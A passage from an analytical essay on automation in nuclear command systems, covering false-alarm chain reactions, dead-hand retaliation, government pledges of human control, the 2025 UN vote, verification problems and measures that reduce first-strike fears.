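A false alarm in one country can trigger real military activity that another country's sensors detect. During false alarms, American fighters and a command aircraft took off in November 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in June 1980. Journalists then asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might respond with their own and start a "chain reaction." An official would not rule it out, and hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about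 the danger. Historians do not know whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert itself or only read about it in the newspapers.

Suppose two rivals automate the early steps of their response. A fault in the first state's warning system produces a false report of an attack, so its software disperses mobile launchers and sends bombers into the air. The second state's software classifies this as preparation for a strike and does the same with its own forces. Within minutes of the false alarm, the first state's software detects these movements, which appear to confirm that an attack is under way.

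The software may treat the second state's reaction as confirmation from an independent source. In the base-rate example, that would raise the calculated chance of a real attack from 9% to 99.9%. But if the second state reacts the same way to every alert, its reaction provides no evidence about whether the first alarm was true, and the actual chance is still 9%. The two countries would have the same weakness as two sensors with a shared fault, and neither could discover it by testing its own equipment.

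People can make this error too, but they act more slowly, and they can telephone the other side or decide to wait. The Americans took almost six minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979. Two automated systems could react to each other several times before officers in either country had finished their first conference. In Payne's games, only the player who suffered an accident knew that it was one, and the same would be true of a real software fault. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought that states might assume the worst and believe that a rival had already connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch. A government that believed this would have less reason to wait for an explanation.

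A system that launches only after nuclear explosions would break this chain at the start, because alerts and bomber flights do not produce explosions. But it would not stop a war that had begun by mistake. Once one state's missiles had landed, the other state's sensors would detect real explosions, and if its leaders were dead or out of contact, its system would retaliate as designed.

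## Whether pledges of human control can relieve the pressure

Governments could agree not to build automated systems that could set each other off by mistake. Several have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but no treaty requires this, and the promises differ in what they cover.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. McGuire, who proposed such a promise while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found it odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks it got into the review almost because they had more pressing things to argue about. The promise required the United States to give up little, since nobody there wanted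 to do what it ruled out.

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shanahan noted in an article for the Arms Control Association that the paper does not mention AI. The State Department drafted a nuclear clause for its international declaration on responsible military AI, but the final version leaves out nuclear weapons. At a 2024 summit on military AI, the three countries and Pakistan endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that, according to Su and colleagues, includes a point on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

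In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," in the White House's words, quoted in BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's official summary made the same point. It was the first time China had said this, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Vaddi, whose office worked on arms control with China at the time, described the affirmation as the same sentence appearing in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and would not call it an agreement.

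The following month, Congress put a version of the principle into law. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, but the provision sets no penalty.

The wording China accepted covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 promises also cover the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. A Western government that let software alone confirm that an attack was under way would arguably break its promise, but China could do the same without breaking its own.

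### How the nuclear powers voted

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

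| State | Clearest public statement on human control | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | The 2022 review and working paper, and the 2024 statement with China | Against |
| **Britain and France** | The 2022 working paper | Against |
| **China** | The 2024 statement with the United States | Abstained |
| **India** | A 2026 statement to the UN that humans should take the decision | Abstained |
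| **Pakistan** | Endorsement of the 2024 blueprint | Abstained |
| **Russia** | No comparable pledge known | Against |
| **Israel** | None known, and it does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons | Against |
| **North Korea** | None known, and its 2022 law orders an "automatic" strike if its command system is in danger | Against |

The vote is a poor guide to these governments' intentions, because Britain, France and the United States opposed a principle they had already announced. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, the three said the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how states run their command systems, as well as AI risks outside those systems. The RSIS researchers suspect that the nuclear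 powers mainly wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour.

Russia objected to the General Assembly taking up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping people in control, which also seems to fit near-term Russian military thinking. Agreement among experts is much weaker than a government pledge. Russia may be unwilling to give one because it would invite questions about Perimeter, even if a crew still carries out Perimeter's last step.

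American resistance to any UN role has grown. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

### What governments agreed in 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. In June, governments met in Geneva for an informal exchange of views, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described as the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices.

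Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in November that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but is less precise, because nobody has defined a "major military operation" or said what the human has to do.

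On the same day, 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The strongest demands come from states without nuclear weapons. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear powers to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

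### What a human in the loop leaves open

All these pledges permit launch on warning as long as a person gives the order, and none sets a minimum time for the decision. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the war of May 2025, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. In 30 seconds, an officer could press a button and satisfy a pledge of human control, but could do little to check the warning.

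The promises may permit some kinds of dead hand, depending on when a human makes the decision. A government with Lowther and McGiffin's system could claim that a human had made "the decision to use nuclear weapons" when the president switched it to automatic. That claim would be harder to defend under the 2022 wording, which also requires a human for the actions that carry out the decision.

It is particularly doubtful that pledges of human control cover retaliation. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but says that "all bets are off" once the weapons are flying. He expects AI to make many decisions after that point, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. A dead hand that waits for nuclear explosions operates only after that point. If other officials interpret the principle of human control as he does, it gives little protection against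 automated retaliation.

Governments also mean different things by human control. Some may require a human "in the loop," who must approve a launch, while others may accept a human "on the loop," who supervises the machine and can stop it. A human on the loop is no safeguard for a state that fears decapitation, because an attack that kills the supervisor or cuts the communication lines leaves nobody able to stop the machine from launching.

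AI can also shape the decision without making it. Shanahan is mainly concerned about software outside the nuclear command system, such as programs that analyse intelligence or run conventional sensors. Their output may reach a president through several reports, and nobody present may know that AI produced it. He wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

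The most serious gap in these pledges is that they do not limit a rival's AI targeting, so a state that fears for its launchers has the same reason to fear for them after signing. The Trump–Xi understanding would require a person to approve a major attack on those launchers, but it would not stop anyone from tracking them. A frightened state that signed would therefore give up one form of protection while still facing the threat. The states most tempted to automate would give up the most, and those with secure forces the least. The promises made so far fit this pattern. The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, while North Korea, which fears decapitation most openly, has made none.

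A pledge might still reduce a different fear, that the pledging state's forces will launch by mistake. In Ellsberg's comparison, this would lower the rival's estimate of its chance of being attacked and so weaken its case for striking first, but only if the rival believes the pledge.

### Turning the principle into rules

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean little unless cooperative agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Others have proposed such safeguards. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants a formal and preferably binding commitment by the major nuclear powers, as well as technical talks on "firebreaks," automatic blocks that would keep AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations,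 and independent auditors would check their practices.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear powers first identify which features of AI they find destabilizing and which nuclear functions need human oversight. These states would then need standards for testing safety and reliability.

A useful rule would cover every step from detection to launch. It would state at which steps a person must act, what evidence that person must see that did not pass through the same software, and what happens if nobody answers. Governments can avoid deciding that last point as long as they promise only "human control." If silence prevents a launch, the state gives up the dead hand. If silence allows a launch, the people in the loop protect against error only while they are alive and connected.

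### The difficulty of verifying automation

Arms control agreements have usually limited things that inspectors can see or measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are trying to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

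A dead hand that ran on a few fixed rules would be easier to check, because an expert could read the rules. Inspectors would still need to know that the program they had read was the one in use and would stay in use. Removing the line of code that requires an officer's confirmation could take minutes and would be invisible to satellites, whereas building 100 extra missiles takes years and satellites might well spot the construction.

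An inspection that found no violation would therefore provide little reassurance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has automated retaliation.

| Chance that inspectors would find a hidden system | Chance that the rival has one after inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|
| **90%, as for a large and visible weapon** | 2.4% |
| **10%, as for secret software** | 18.4% |

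Inspectors might be able to verify hardware more easily than software. A state could show that its launch equipment works only when two people turn keys by hand, too far apart for one person to reach both. No software update could remove this barrier to automated launch. But inspecting one launch centre would not reveal whether the others had the same equipment, or whether orders could reach the missiles by a separate route, such as Perimeter's command rockets. A state that feared decapitation would be especially unwilling to show foreigners how it transmits launch orders.

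Bluffing makes the problem worse. A government that has promised human control has a reason to hide a dead hand, but if it fears decapitation, it also has a reason to let rivals suspect that one exists. It could sign the pledge, hint that it has a backup, and refuse inspection on security grounds. Its rival could not tell whether it had such a system or was bluffing. Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing.

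An unverified pledge still has some uses. It gives officers and engineers an official rule to cite when someone proposes removing a safeguard. It may also help two governments that both prefer restraint, as talk does in Baliga and Sjöström's model when each side is already almost sure that the other prefers restraint. It is hard for a government to be that sure if the other side is hunting its submarines.

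### Measures that address the fear

Other measures would make a first strike less likely to succeed, or make a mistaken launch less likely. The table compares their effects on each side.

| Measure | Whom it reassures | Whom it may alarm | Why a state with an AI lead might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More survivable forces and command systems** | The state that fears a first strike | A rival that plans to destroy its weapons in a war | It cannot easily prevent this, and it gains an opponent that can afford to wait |
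| **Limits on surveillance, submarine hunting or missile defence** | States with small or exposed forces | The leading state's planners, and allies that rely on its protection | Its lead may not last, and a calmer rival is less likely to launch by mistake |
| **Fail-safe reviews** | The reviewing state's leaders, and rivals if they learn what it fixed | Few, unless the findings expose weaknesses | It needs no concession to a rival |
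| **Notification and incident agreements** | Both sides | Officers who expect false notices or leaks | They are cheap and reveal little about its AI |
| **Slower launch procedures** | Rivals that fear a mistaken launch | A state whose missiles would not survive the delay | Its submarines allow it to wait |

Better command systems address the motive for a dead hand most directly, because they make a strike on the leadership less likely to work. They are also among the least provocative measures. An extra airborne command post or radio link adds no warheads, although a rival planning such a strike will not welcome it.

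Even the United States may need better protection for its weapons. A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems might help rivals find American submarines. According to Su and colleagues, the report proposed putting some land-based missiles on mobile launchers as a second means of retaliation. A state that expects to need this kind of backup has some reason to tolerate other states having it too.

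Limits on counterforce would do more than pledges of human control to reassure a state that fears a first strike, but few would be easy to verify. The 1972 treaty on missile defence worked partly because radars and interceptor sites are large and fixed. Inspectors cannot count tracking algorithms, and a satellite that gives warning of launches looks much like one that helps to choose targets. An agreement to keep attack submarines out of each other's patrol areas would also be hard to verify, because the threatened state would have to detect violations and might never hear a quiet submarine.

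A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of how well a state has guarded its weapons against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Williams argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews that systems mostly behave as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Reviews would also need new expertise, because most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. Reviews are especially useful because a state can carry one out alone and in secret, and it makes a false launch less likely whether or not anyone else believes it took place. However, a review does not make the state's missiles harder to find.

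Notification agreements help with alarms that better sensors cannot resolve, such as the one after the Soviet training launch of March 1980. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. A similar rule for AI might require a government to tell its rival at once if faulty warning software had sent launchers out of their garrisons. The government would have to admit a weakness, and the message would have to arrive before the rival's forces reacted.

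The United States and China have begun to build such channels. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to create one for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi proposed a crisis mechanism in November that would include Russia. These steps are small, but they do not require either side to prove what its software does.

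India favours de-alerting, which makes weapons slower to launch, and de-targeting, which removes their target data. It also told the UN that it would turn its no-first-use policy into a legal agreement with other states, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). De-alerting would give people time to check a warning, but it would leave silo missiles exposed, so a state needs survivable weapons before it can safely slow down the rest. De-targeting is easier to accept and less useful, because a crew can reload the data without outsiders knowing.

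### When safer forces look threatening

Steps that protect a state's ability to retaliate can also frighten its rivals. Russia presents its Poseidon drone as an answer to American missile defences, but McGuire said American officials have long worried about accidental use and escalation. Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads partly to get past Indian defences, but those warheads could also be aimed at several Indian bases. India has put some missiles in sealed canisters that let crews keep warheads attached on mobile launchers. This may help the missiles survive, but Su and colleagues note that some analysts see it as a move towards launch on warning.

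The usual reply is that survivable weapons provoke rivals less than accurate ones do. Suppose a worried state can afford 50 new missiles. It could put them in silos, with three accurate warheads on each. Those 150 warheads would threaten 75 of its rival's missiles, with two aimed at each silo. The rival could use 100 warheads to destroy all 50 missiles and the 150 warheads on them, if every pair of its warheads worked. Each side would then gain by firing first.

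The state could instead put the 50 missiles on mobile launchers, each with one warhead accurate enough to hit a city but not to destroy a silo. The rival would have to find each launcher before it could destroy it. Both purchases increase the damage the state could do to cities, but only the silo missiles help it disarm its rival. In Ellsberg's terms, the silo missiles make a first strike more attractive to both sides, whereas the mobile missiles make one less attractive to the rival without adding to the state's ability to strike first.

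The distinction is less clear for real weapons, because some are both hard to find and accurate. American missile submarines reassure Washington because they can hide, but they also carry missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, which alarms Moscow and Beijing. A state that wants safety without alarming its rivals would do better to spend on decoys, shelters and communications than on more accurate warheads.

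Some alarm would remain even then, because a government that hopes to limit damage in a war by destroying enemy weapons will regard every surviving weapon as a loss. Its rival can remove that complaint only by leaving its weapons vulnerable, and the rival would then still have a reason to automate retaliation.

### What the leading state would gain

A state that is ahead in AI may see no reason to accept limits. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States led China by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." China insists that the United States and Russia cut their much larger nuclear arsenals before it accepts limits. The last treaty limiting those arsenals expired in February 2026.

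The leader's main reason to compromise is that a frightened rival endangers it. Suppose the leader expects a 0.1% yearly chance of deliberate nuclear war and could halve the damage by tracking its rival's launchers. Tracking would then reduce expected damage as much as cutting the yearly chance of war by 0.05 percentage points. But if tracking leads the rival to install the system from the earlier example, with its 0.7% yearly risk of false launch, the yearly risk to the leader rises by 0.7 percentage points. The leader is therefore safer without tracking if tracking raises the chance that the rival will automate by more than about 7 percentage points.

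The result depends heavily on how likely war seems. If the yearly chance of deliberate war is 1%, halving the damage is worth ten times as much, and the tracking is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of automation by more than about 71 percentage points. A leader is therefore most likely to accept limits when relations are calm and the rival is least afraid. The limits would also have to survive the first serious crisis, when the leader would be tempted to abandon them.

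The leading country might also want rules that will protect it after its rival catches up. A limit on tracking submarines would take away an American advantage now, but it would protect American submarines if China later learned to find them. A government that expects its lead to keep growing will not find this argument persuasive. A government that believes its rivals would never automate retaliation will not accept limits to prevent a false launch, because it will see no such risk.
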